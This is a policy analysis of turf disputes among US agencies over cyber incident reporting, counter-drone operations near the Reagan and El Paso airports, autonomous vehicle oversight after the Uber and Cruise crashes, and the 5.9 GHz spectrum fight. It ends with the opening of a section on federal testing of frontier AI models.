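
CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version. In July 2026 the agency expected to finish by September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists a Homeland Security shutdown among the causes of the delay. The final rule went to OMB for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

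Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a closer fit with other federal rules. In September, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Outsiders could not check this because the text was not public. In October, Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed the scope, the deadlines and the fit with other rules as matters companies might want to lobby OMB about.

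ONCD asked the public in 2023 how to align cyber regulations more generally, but it cannot order independent regulators such as the SEC to change their rules. In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford proposed having the national cyber director lead a committee to align the rules, but the bill did not pass before that Congress ended. GAO has since held three panels on the subject, and operators at the latest one again said they had to report a single incident to several agencies (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*).

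Agencies are still adding reporting requirements. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that a rule that would require federal contractors to report breaches of sensitive government information within 72 hours was nearly final in October. Its deadline is at least as long as the one the council recommended, so agencies may be moving toward similar deadlines.

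On December 7, the White House also told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage companies to voluntarily share more about threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

### Partial records

No agency has a complete picture of attacks. The FBI's complaint center received ransomware reports from 870 critical infrastructure organizations in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023, but nobody can tell how much of that 37 percent rise came from more attacks and how much from more reporting. The Treasury counted $886 million in ransomware-related incidents in 2021 from financial companies' reports, which are more informative about payments than about how the attackers got in. The SEC learns only of material incidents at public companies, and the health department mainly of exposed medical records.

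CISA was meant to combine these records, but it still depends largely on voluntary reports. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to it, though it has also received reports from pipeline operators under TSA's directive. CISA introduced a more detailed voluntary form in November 2026. The FBI has its own website for voluntary reports, so a victim that wants to help both agencies may have to describe the attack twice.

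Rivalry explains only part of this. GAO attributes the uncertainty about ransomware to reporting being generally voluntary, which is a gap in the law. Companies also told the council they feared their reports would be made public, since legal protection for reports varies by agency. The dispute between CISA and the FBI did not stop the 2022 act, and the documented reasons for the rule's delay do not include a rival agency blocking it. The agencies' separate powers matter more after a report arrives. Until the act's sharing requirement takes effect, the act does not require the OCC to pass the bank's Tuesday notice to CISA.

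The final rule would only partly close the gap, since the 2024 proposal covered about 316,000 entities but left out many small businesses. CISA would also need enough staff to read the reports. It told GAO in 2024 that it was hiring people to review and share them, but that was before the 2025 staff cuts.

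## Drones: air safety against security agencies

Poor coordination between agencies over drones can endanger an airliner, while poor coordination over cyberattack rules leaves companies with more forms to fill in. The FAA is responsible for safe airspace and regulates drones because they are legally aircraft. Police forces and the military want to stop drones that smuggle drugs, watch bases or threaten crowds, but their methods can affect other aircraft.

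Most drones depend on radio signals from an operator and on satellite navigation. An agency can jam those signals with noise, send false ones, or hack into the connection and take control. It can also shoot the drone down or burn it with a laser. A powerful jammer may also interfere with an airliner's instruments, and a laser beam that misses the drone could hit an aircraft beyond it.

Many methods of stopping a drone can be crimes unless Congress permits them. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) explains that intercepting a drone's control signal may break wiretap law, and that destroying the drone may break the Aircraft Sabotage Act. In theory, a police officer who shot down a drone could face the same charge as someone who sabotaged a passenger jet.

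### What Congress allowed

Between 2016 and 2018 Congress exempted four departments from these laws for particular purposes.

| Department | Since | What it may protect |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | December 2016 | Sites for listed missions, such as nuclear deterrence and missile defense |
| Energy | December 2016 | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Homeland Security | October 2018 | Border agency facilities, people under Secret Service protection, federal buildings |
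| Justice | October 2018 | Federal prisons and courts, people under FBI or Marshals Service protection |

Homeland Security and Justice may also protect major public events. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lets them track a drone by intercepting its communications, warn the operator, disrupt or take over the controls, confiscate the drone, or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. They must coordinate with the FAA whenever this might affect aviation safety. The Pentagon's statute, which has the same title, grants similar powers and imposes a similar duty to coordinate.

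Neither statute provides a way to settle a disagreement. If the secretary of transportation warns that the Pentagon's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the secretary of defense must consult about reducing the harm but does not need permission to go ahead. A joint committee of the Pentagon, the attorney general and the FAA must meet at least three times a year, but only to exchange information and advice. The FAA therefore cannot veto a shot at a drone, but it can close the airspace to keep other aircraft out of the way.

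The Homeland Security and Justice powers were due to expire after four years, in October 2022. Congress then kept them going with short extensions, and the Code's notes list nine between December 2022 and March 2025, including one of only five weeks. In remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2024), Senator Gary Peters warned on December 20, 2024 that the powers would run out at midnight, and the next extension became law a day later. They expired again on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress had not restored them by late October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025).

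The defense act of December 2025 ended this uncertainty for several years by extending the powers of Homeland Security and Justice to September 2031 and the Pentagon's to the end of 2030. The first two departments may now act to enforce the law or protect the public, as well as to guard particular sites. State and local police received similar powers for the first time, provided the Justice Department trains and certifies them. They may use only equipment on a list that six federal bodies maintain jointly. The FCC is one of the six because jamming involves radio spectrum.

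### False collision alerts near Reagan airport

In early March 2025, pilots near Reagan National Airport in Washington received urgent warnings to avoid aircraft that were not there. About a month earlier, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

The warnings came from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which airliners carry in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. It sends a radio signal that makes the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the delay before each reply to calculate the aircraft's distance, and repeated replies to calculate how fast that distance is shrinking. If a collision looks likely within seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot to climb or descend. A transmitter on a nearby frequency can interfere with the system.

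A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) relays the FAA's account of ten false resolution advisories and three aircraft being told to break off their landings. FAA specialists analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service, part of Homeland Security, had switched on at a nearby military site.

The FAA had already approved the equipment for use on a set frequency, with filters to protect neighboring ones. The FAA said that the Secret Service had agreed to these limits, then operated outside them and gave no notice of switching the equipment on. If so, the FAA's review had identified the right danger, but nobody made sure that the operators kept to the limits.

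Other accounts differ. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees aviation, said the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing the equipment despite an FAA warning not to, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). The Secret Service denied involvement, according to the headline of Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The spectrum analysis is good evidence of where the signal came from, but it cannot establish what the two agencies had agreed beforehand. For that, the letter relies on the FAA's account.

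Homeland Security began an internal investigation. The December 2025 act later created a fine of up to $100,000 for anyone who uses the Homeland Security and Justice powers and knowingly skips the required coordination. The fine would be hard to apply to a case like Reagan, where the operators might say that they had coordinated but then got the settings wrong.

### The closure of El Paso's airspace

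In February 2026 the dispute was about LOCUST, an anti-drone laser that the Army had lent to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Homeland Security agency that guards the border. Mexican drug cartels fly drones across the border to carry drugs and watch agents. FAA staff were still assessing the laser's risk to other aircraft. According to a New York Times report quoted by The War Zone, they had warned the Pentagon that they would have to close the nearby airspace if they didn't get enough time and information to finish.

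CBP used the laser anyway, near Fort Bliss, the Army base beside El Paso. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) cites a source who said the object the laser shot down was a balloon. According to Kim, Finley and colleagues' *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026), the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet later in the month, but the Pentagon wanted to continue without waiting.

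At about 9 p.m. on February 10, controllers in El Paso's tower read an FAA notice that the airspace below 18,000 feet would close at 11:30 that night for ten days. The FAA cited "special security reasons". *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso* (Kelly, Hobbs and Mata, 2026) calls the closure the first major airspace shutdown since September 11, 2001. An Army official told Veronica Escobar, the city's representative in Congress, that the laser trial had ten days left to run, which would explain the length of the closure.

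The FAA lifted the order over the city the next morning. By then airlines had canceled 14 flights, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the Pentagon had halted an incursion by cartel drones. That explanation is weak, since Homeland Security had detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the second half of 2024 without anyone closing an airport. Several unnamed officials blamed the laser dispute instead.

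Accounts differ on who knew about the closure in advance. Neither El Paso's mayor nor Escobar did. In a CNN story carried by KEYT, one official said Duffy knew but "didn't tell anyone", while another blamed the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, for acting without alerting the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security. A third person disputed that the FAA had left the White House uninformed. All three had an interest in who was blamed.

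The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that two Democratic congressmen, Rick Larsen and André Carson, blamed "ham-handed language" that the White House had forced into the December defense act. The amended statute leaves the final decision with the Pentagon but still requires coordination, as does the statute covering CBP. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wrote that using the laser without adequate coordination "likely violated the law". Lending the laser may have made matters worse, because each department could assume that the other was dealing with the FAA.

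About two weeks after the closure, soldiers near Fort Hancock, Texas, shot down a CBP drone with a laser. CBP had not told the military about the flight. The FAA closed airspace again. According to Cantwell, leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies at a classified briefing on March 4.

### The laser test and the agreement

On March 7 and 8, officials from several agencies, including the FAA, met at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to test a laser system of this kind. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) describes two of the trials. In one, the testers fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds from the laser's maximum effective range, and defense officials said it did no damage. In the other, they flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether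 this would stop the laser from firing, and it did. The laser also shut down unexpectedly at one point, and the testers worked out that it had picked up the signal of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away.

The shut-off is reassuring for airliners, which constantly broadcast their positions, but some small aircraft do not. The FAA considered warning pilots without such equipment to be careful around El Paso, according to Hvylya's summary of a New York Times report. The fuselage trial is also limited evidence, because a beam normally weakens with distance and an aircraft could be closer than the fuselage was. Besides damaging metal, a laser can injure a pilot's eyes.

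The two sides were still arguing in March. At a White House meeting led by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Pentagon officials pressed Duffy and Bedford to accept the laser. The FAA warned that it could cause "fatalities or permanent injury to civilians" and offered temporary flight restrictions so that testing could continue, but the Pentagon wanted to use the laser more widely.

On April 10 the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon. Bedford said a thorough assessment had found no increased risk to the flying public. The agreement lets the military use counter-drone systems under pre-approved conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The test results may have persuaded the FAA, or it may have given in to White House pressure. Outsiders cannot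 easily tell, because the Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to release the agreement and the FAA did not immediately respond to a request for it.

The military has since used the laser regularly. In September, military officials said that the laser had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone flights near the border fell by three quarters (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*). Two weeks is too short to show whether the cartels gave up or were waiting to see how the laser worked. Defense officials had also considered placing a laser at Fort McNair in Washington, near Reagan airport (AVweb, *Pentagon Considers Anti-Drone Lasers in Washington*).

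### What the FAA can test

The FAA's expertise is strongest in radio. It can work out which frequencies a counter-drone device may safely use, and its specialists traced the interference at Reagan afterwards. But it had to rely on the Pentagon to assess the laser. According to the FAA's announcement, the assessment followed from "observing demonstrations" of the system on a military range, with equipment the military operated.

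The FAA has also tested equipment at airports, starting with drone-detection systems in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 it told airports that crowded radio frequencies had made drones hard to detect and that the systems had raised many false alarms. Congress then ordered a larger program that included equipment for stopping drones, and the FAA chose five airports for it in 2021.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) criticizes the FAA's planning for drones. The FAA wanted many more drones to fly routinely, including beyond their operators' sight, and it also wanted airports to have equipment that could detect and disable drones. It acknowledged that this equipment might interfere with routine drone flights but had not said how it would assess the effects. The Department of Transportation agreed to fix this, but in March 2026 the strategy that was supposed to include the assessment was still under review.

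A separate problem is telling a harmless drone from a dangerous one. Under the FAA's Remote ID rule, most drones must broadcast an identification number, their position, and the position of the operator or the takeoff point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the broadcast, and the FAA can match the number to a registered owner. In June 2024, GAO found that the state and local police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was building a system to give police the owners' details but had no plan or timetable for finishing it. Remote ID also does little against smugglers, who can switch it off.

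### Was the FAA too slow?

The security agencies argue that drones are already a daily threat and that the FAA handles each new countermeasure without urgency. At the White House meeting, Pentagon officials called the laser essential against the cartels. The FAA has an incentive to be cautious, because the public would blame it for a crash but not for drugs that a drone carried over the border. Its caution also comes from its practice of approving aircraft designs before sale, whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles. Apart from the security agencies' complaints, the unfinished drone strategy is evidence that the FAA can be slow.

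The laser is a weaker example. The FAA had asked for information as well as time, and the Pentagon controlled the laser and the data about it. Once both sides cooperated, the main test took two days and the agreement followed within five weeks. The Pentagon described the March test as part of a partnership with the FAA that had lasted several years (Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*). If that is accurate, the two agencies could have run the test before anyone took the laser to El Paso, and both share some responsibility for the delay.

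### Expertise, gaps and duplication

The FAA had trouble getting access to the equipment. Nothing in these cases suggests that it lost experts to the security agencies or stopped hiring because of them, as NIST may have done when it relied on the NSA. The FAA was also in a stronger position than NIST because it could close the airspace on its own. Closing the airspace was a crude way to win an argument, and El Paso's residents suffered for it, but the joint test took place within a month.

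The largest gap was at airports. Federal plans expected local police to respond first to a drone, but until December 2025 Congress had not given them the power to disable one. Homeland Security or Justice could step in only if the drone posed a threat and the department's head designated the airport for an emergency response. Federal teams also didn't have enough people to cover everything, and FBI and Justice officials told Congress that the FBI could protect only a fraction of special events.

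The new law formally closes this gap, but few officers have been trained under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the FBI's training center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, 2026. The country has roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies. Certified agencies must submit a notice before any operation to stop drones and notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on their equipment. That would help controllers quickly trace false alerts like those at Reagan, but it would not prevent the first ones.

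Several agencies now test counter-drone equipment. In the autumn of 2026, Homeland Security tested systems on the Choctaw Nation's reservation, mainly ones that physically hit the drone (Brest, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*, 2026). The Army's best-known test was of a laser, so GAO would probably class this as overlap rather than duplication. Some overlap is unavoidable because Congress required both Homeland Security and Justice to evaluate equipment before using it. In July 2026, the FCC issued four decisions to reduce the delays its own rules cause in counter-drone work, one of which gave blanket temporary permission to use the necessary spectrum (Holland & Knight, 2026).

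Turf fights explain only some of these failures. A budget standoff in Congress let the powers lapse in 2025. At Fort Hancock, CBP and the military were on the same side but failed to tell each other what they were flying. Crash investigators criticized the Army and the FAA for not sharing their data on close calls around Reagan before the January 2025 collision, but that failure had nothing to do with drones. An operator's error may have caused the false alerts a few weeks after the collision.

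El Paso is the best evidence that a fight over authority did harm, because the FAA gave a warning, the laser was used before its review was finished, and the FAA then carried out its threat. But the public account depends heavily on unnamed officials, and in June 2026 Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still asking the Pentagon and the FAA for an official report on the cause of the closure (Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

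## Autonomous vehicles: safety regulators, crash investigators, states and the radio spectrum

Cars, unlike aircraft, need no federal approval of their design before sale. Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA can test vehicles once they are on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. The states license drivers and write traffic laws. The NTSB investigates crashes but can only recommend changes.

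This division was fairly clear when every car had a human driver. An automated driving system is software that does all the driving, sometimes only within a limited area or in good weather. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, still needs a person to watch the road. When software does all the driving, the vehicle is also the driver, so NHTSA and the states could each claim the job of judging how well it drives, or each leave it to the other.

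Self-certification leaves another gap because companies can certify vehicles only against existing standards, and in 2019 NHTSA had none for automated driving. A company could install its own software in an ordinary car that already met the other standards and test it on public roads without asking NHTSA.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 370 feet away and traveling at 45 miles per hour. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash rather than prevent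 it, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was distracted by her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. This broke no federal standard, because neither feature was mandatory.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona set no special conditions for companies that tested with an operator on board. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and Arizona officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

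NHTSA had only voluntary guidance, which encouraged developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 areas of safety. The agency did not publish any evaluation of them. By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including those for keeping operators attentive.

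NHTSA (2020) declined in a March 2020 letter to the NTSB's chairman, writing that developers had reached no consensus on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

NHTSA had a point about measurement. The NTSB acknowledged that it would be difficult to devise a standard test of how well software perceives the road. California shows how a poor measure can mislead. The state made companies report how often their software or operators switched off automated driving, and critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

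But a regulator would not have needed such a measure of the software to ask about Uber's worst failings. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video it recorded of them. A regulator reading a mandatory safety plan could have asked about both. The NTSB's proposal would have given NHTSA a reason to learn what to ask, though it would not have guaranteed that the agency asked the right questions.

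The NTSB wanted NHTSA to take on more work and NHTSA did not want it, so this was not a contest for control. NHTSA's reluctance fits Wilson's observation that agencies avoid tasks unlike the ones they already do. Judging a company's plan for an unfinished product is very different from writing standards for brakes. The Transportation Department's general preference for voluntary guidance could also explain the refusal.

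The states filled the gap unevenly. California required permits, and applicants had to train their operators and test first in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving it. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced their guidance. Arizona barred Uber from testing but had not changed its rules for anyone else by November 2019. As of June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing. The NTSB favored stricter state review, though it conceded that no comprehensive study had examined whether the existing state rules worked.

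### Crash data without a new law

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. The 1966 law already let NHTSA demand reports from manufacturers, so the agency didn't need a vote in Congress or a long rulemaking process. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA's sources of timely crash notices before the order were limited and differed from one company to another.

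Under the version in force in 2023, a company had one day to report certain crashes and had to update its report on the tenth day. It had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA could seek a fine for every day a company failed to comply.

The order gave NHTSA crash counts but not crash rates, because it did not require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven. A company with 20 crashes might be safer than one with five if it drove ten times as far. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details.

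### What Cruise told each agency

The order's first major test came in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled toward the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

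Cruise had to deal with several public bodies, and they learned different things. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its permits to drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated its passenger service.

| Body | October 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | On a morning video call, the video cut out before the car moved again, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m., then a written report at 2:37 p.m. that left the dragging out | The ten-day report also left it out; an update on November 3 included it |
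| DMV | At 11:30 a.m. Cruise staff showed a video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped | Received the full video on October 13 |
| CPUC | On a call at about 12:30 p.m., a Cruise employee did not mention the dragging. He says he offered to show the video; the CPUC's analyst says he did not | Received the full video on October 19, with a written answer that described the pullover but not the dragging |
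| San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments | At 3:30 p.m. Cruise staff played the full video repeatedly and confirmed, when asked, that the car had moved with the woman underneath | |

Most of these details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

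Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the October 3 meetings. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and they planned to let the video "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone intended to mislead the regulators.

Cruise's later admission is hard to reconcile with that finding. In November 2024, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. A company may accept responsibility to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what each employee intended.

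Dividing oversight among several agencies both helped and hurt. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, so having more than one regulator helped expose the omission. But NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon, and the DMV did not get it for another ten days. The DMV had the power to take Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads immediately. One agency with NHTSA's information and the DMV's power could have acted sooner.

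California's own reporting rules also had a gap. The DMV asked for a written description on its crash form, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars with testing permits. The car in this crash was operating under a deployment permit, which allows public service. If Cruise was right, a company had to tell the DMV less about a crash once its cars moved from testing to deployment.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Fines followed more slowly:

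- The CPUC's penalty was $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC ruling asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the final amount was the most the commission could impose.
- NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 also required two years of reports on Cruise's mileage, software changes and traffic violations.
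- The criminal fine was $500,000.

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing the permits probably mattered far more to the company than the fines.

### Looser reporting and fewer staff

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. From June 16, companies had five days instead of one to file their first report (Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*). They no longer had to report a crash that another company had already reported (FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). ASA, a trade association for repair shops, writes that some crashes causing less than $1,000 of damage also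 became exempt.

The longer deadline may do little harm. Cruise met the one-day deadline with a report that left out the most important fact, and NHTSA learned that fact from the video. The other two changes reduce paperwork, but they also give NHTSA less information. A second company's report helps NHTSA check the first company's, and minor crashes can warn of serious ones. Most of Uber's 37 earlier incidents in Arizona were minor, but in one a test car drove into a post beside a bicycle lane.

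NHTSA can weaken the order as easily as it created it. The agency once planned to make the order a permanent rule, which would have been harder to undo, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

The agency also had fewer people to read the reports. According to press reports in February 2025, dismissals during the government-wide cuts had removed three of the roughly seven employees in its automation safety office. NHTSA as a whole expected to shrink from 772 employees to 555 by the end of May, a loss of 28 percent, mainly through buyouts. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting effort, also ran Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating. That was a serious conflict of interest, but the cuts were large across the government, so they do not show that Tesla was the reason. No rival agency took over the work or gained the staff.

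NHTSA has continued to open investigations. In August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. In October it opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations by Tesla cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software, which still needs a human to supervise it. These cases depend on the same small group of specialists who would have to judge any mandatory safety assessment.

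### The fight over 5.9 gigahertz

The Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent, lost a more conventional turf fight in 2020. In 1999 the FCC had reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, for vehicles to communicate with each other and with roadside equipment. Cars would constantly broadcast their position and speed, so drivers approaching a blind corner could get a warning about a car that they couldn't see and their own car's radar couldn't detect.

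Two decades later, few cars had the radios. The FCC's *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020) argued that the technology had "barely been deployed" and the spectrum had gone largely unused. The FCC proposed giving the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar unlicensed devices. Vehicles would keep the upper 30 but have to switch to a newer, incompatible radio technology based on cellular networks.

The Transportation Department objected that 30 megahertz was too little, that the newer technology had not proved itself in heavy traffic, and that Wi-Fi would interfere with what remained. The last objection was a question of engineering. No transmitter stays perfectly within its assigned frequencies, and some of its power leaks into the neighboring ones. Distance makes this worse than it sounds. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a car is 10 meters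 from a Wi-Fi device and 300 meters from another car that is sending a warning, and both transmit at the same power. The Wi-Fi signal arrives stronger by a factor of

(300 ÷ 10)² = 900

If one part in 900 of the Wi-Fi device's power leaks into the vehicle channel, the leak is as strong as the warning. Walls weaken the Wi-Fi signal, and the department was particularly worried about outdoor devices. The FCC had also just opened the frequencies above the vehicle band to Wi-Fi, so signals could leak into the band from both sides.

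The department cited its own laboratory tests and those of an industry consortium, which both found significant interference. It complained that the FCC thought its plan made further interference tests unnecessary, in filings that Cooper (2020), a Commerce Department spectrum official, forwarded to the commission. The FCC relied instead on limiting how much power unlicensed devices could use and how much they could leak. The two sides could also disagree about what counted as harm. The FCC defines interference as harmful if it endangers a safety service or "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service, so a leak that instruments can measure may still be acceptable.

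Both agencies had a stake in the outcome. The FCC wanted more spectrum for wireless broadband, and the Transportation Department had promoted vehicle radio for two decades. The department seems to have had the better evidence on interference, since it had run tests and complained that the FCC had offered none. It also noted that the FCC had recently given unlicensed devices 1,200 megahertz of nearby spectrum, so another 45 megahertz would add less than 4 percent.

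The department's own record weakened its case, because the FCC was in part taking spectrum that the department had failed to put to use. Transportation officials from all 50 states signed a letter supporting the department's position, but Colorado, which wrote separately to describe its progress, had just under 200 devices statewide. NHTSA could have increased that number by requiring the radios in new cars. It proposed doing so in January 2017 but never finished the rule.

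On November 6, 2020, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) wrote to the FCC, complaining that it had "substituted its judgment for DOT's on questions of transportation safety" and asking it to pause. Twelve days later the FCC approved the plan, with three commissioners approving, two concurring and none opposed (FCC 2020). A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The FCC (2024) later rejected further challenges from carmakers and a group promoting the cellular technology, maintaining that its technical rules minimized the risk of harmful interference.

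Both agencies kept their experts, but the FCC could disregard those at the Transportation Department because it had the final say over the spectrum. The harm to safety is uncertain, because nobody knows how many cars would have had the radios by now. The effect on driverless cars was probably small. The department acknowledged that they did not need the radios, though it expected the radios to improve them.

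### An investigator without powers

Supporters of the NTSB argue that its independence makes the whole system more expert. Because it writes no vehicle standards and promotes no industry, it can criticize companies and regulators without defending its own earlier decisions. The Tempe investigation supports this argument. The NTSB got access to Uber's data and staff and published a detailed account that explained why NHTSA's guidance was inadequate. NHTSA's reply was also public. In the Cruise case, by contrast, the fullest public account of what the regulators were told came from a law firm working for the company.

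Uber began making safety changes before the NTSB finished its report. It created a separate safety department, put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators in real time. Many of these changes followed a review that Uber had commissioned, so they were not due solely to the NTSB.

NHTSA did not automatically learn what the NTSB knew. It rejected both recommendations, and the 2021 crash-reporting order gave it data on crashes, not an assessment of safety before testing. The Tempe report also took 20 months, during which companies kept testing in Arizona under the same rules. An investigator that waits for a serious crash learns much more about a few failures than about the safety of a whole fleet. NWA Online's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019) reported that NHTSA was also investigating the Tempe crash. Some of that work probably overlapped with the NTSB's, but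 only NHTSA could follow its findings with a recall.

The two agencies' work on Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, shows how they can complement each other. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled its software in December. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, after the cars had continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. NHTSA acted faster and could legally demand a fix, while the NTSB could examine why the fix had not worked and whether NHTSA had done enough.

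The board's independence also has limits. President Trump fired its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The board may be less willing to criticize the president's regulators if the president can dismiss its members.

A draft House bill in January 2026 revived the NTSB's idea, which NHTSA had refused. It would have required developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It would also have raised the cap on vehicles that each maker could exempt from existing standards, from 2,500 a year to 90,000. NHTSA would then need staff who could tell whether a well-written safety case was also sound, but in 2025 it had lost nearly half of the small office best suited to judge that.

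## Testing frontier AI models: Commerce, the NSA and the White House, 2023 to 2026

No federal law requires an AI company to test a model or certify anything about it before release, whereas carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. Since 2024 some AI companies have voluntarily let a small Commerce Department unit test their models. By 2026 the models had become good enough at breaking into computers that the White House and the security agencies wanted more say over the testing. The unit lost much of its freedom to publish and to deal with other agencies.

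### The first agreements

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of NIST and had no power to demand access to a model or delay a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after releasing them.

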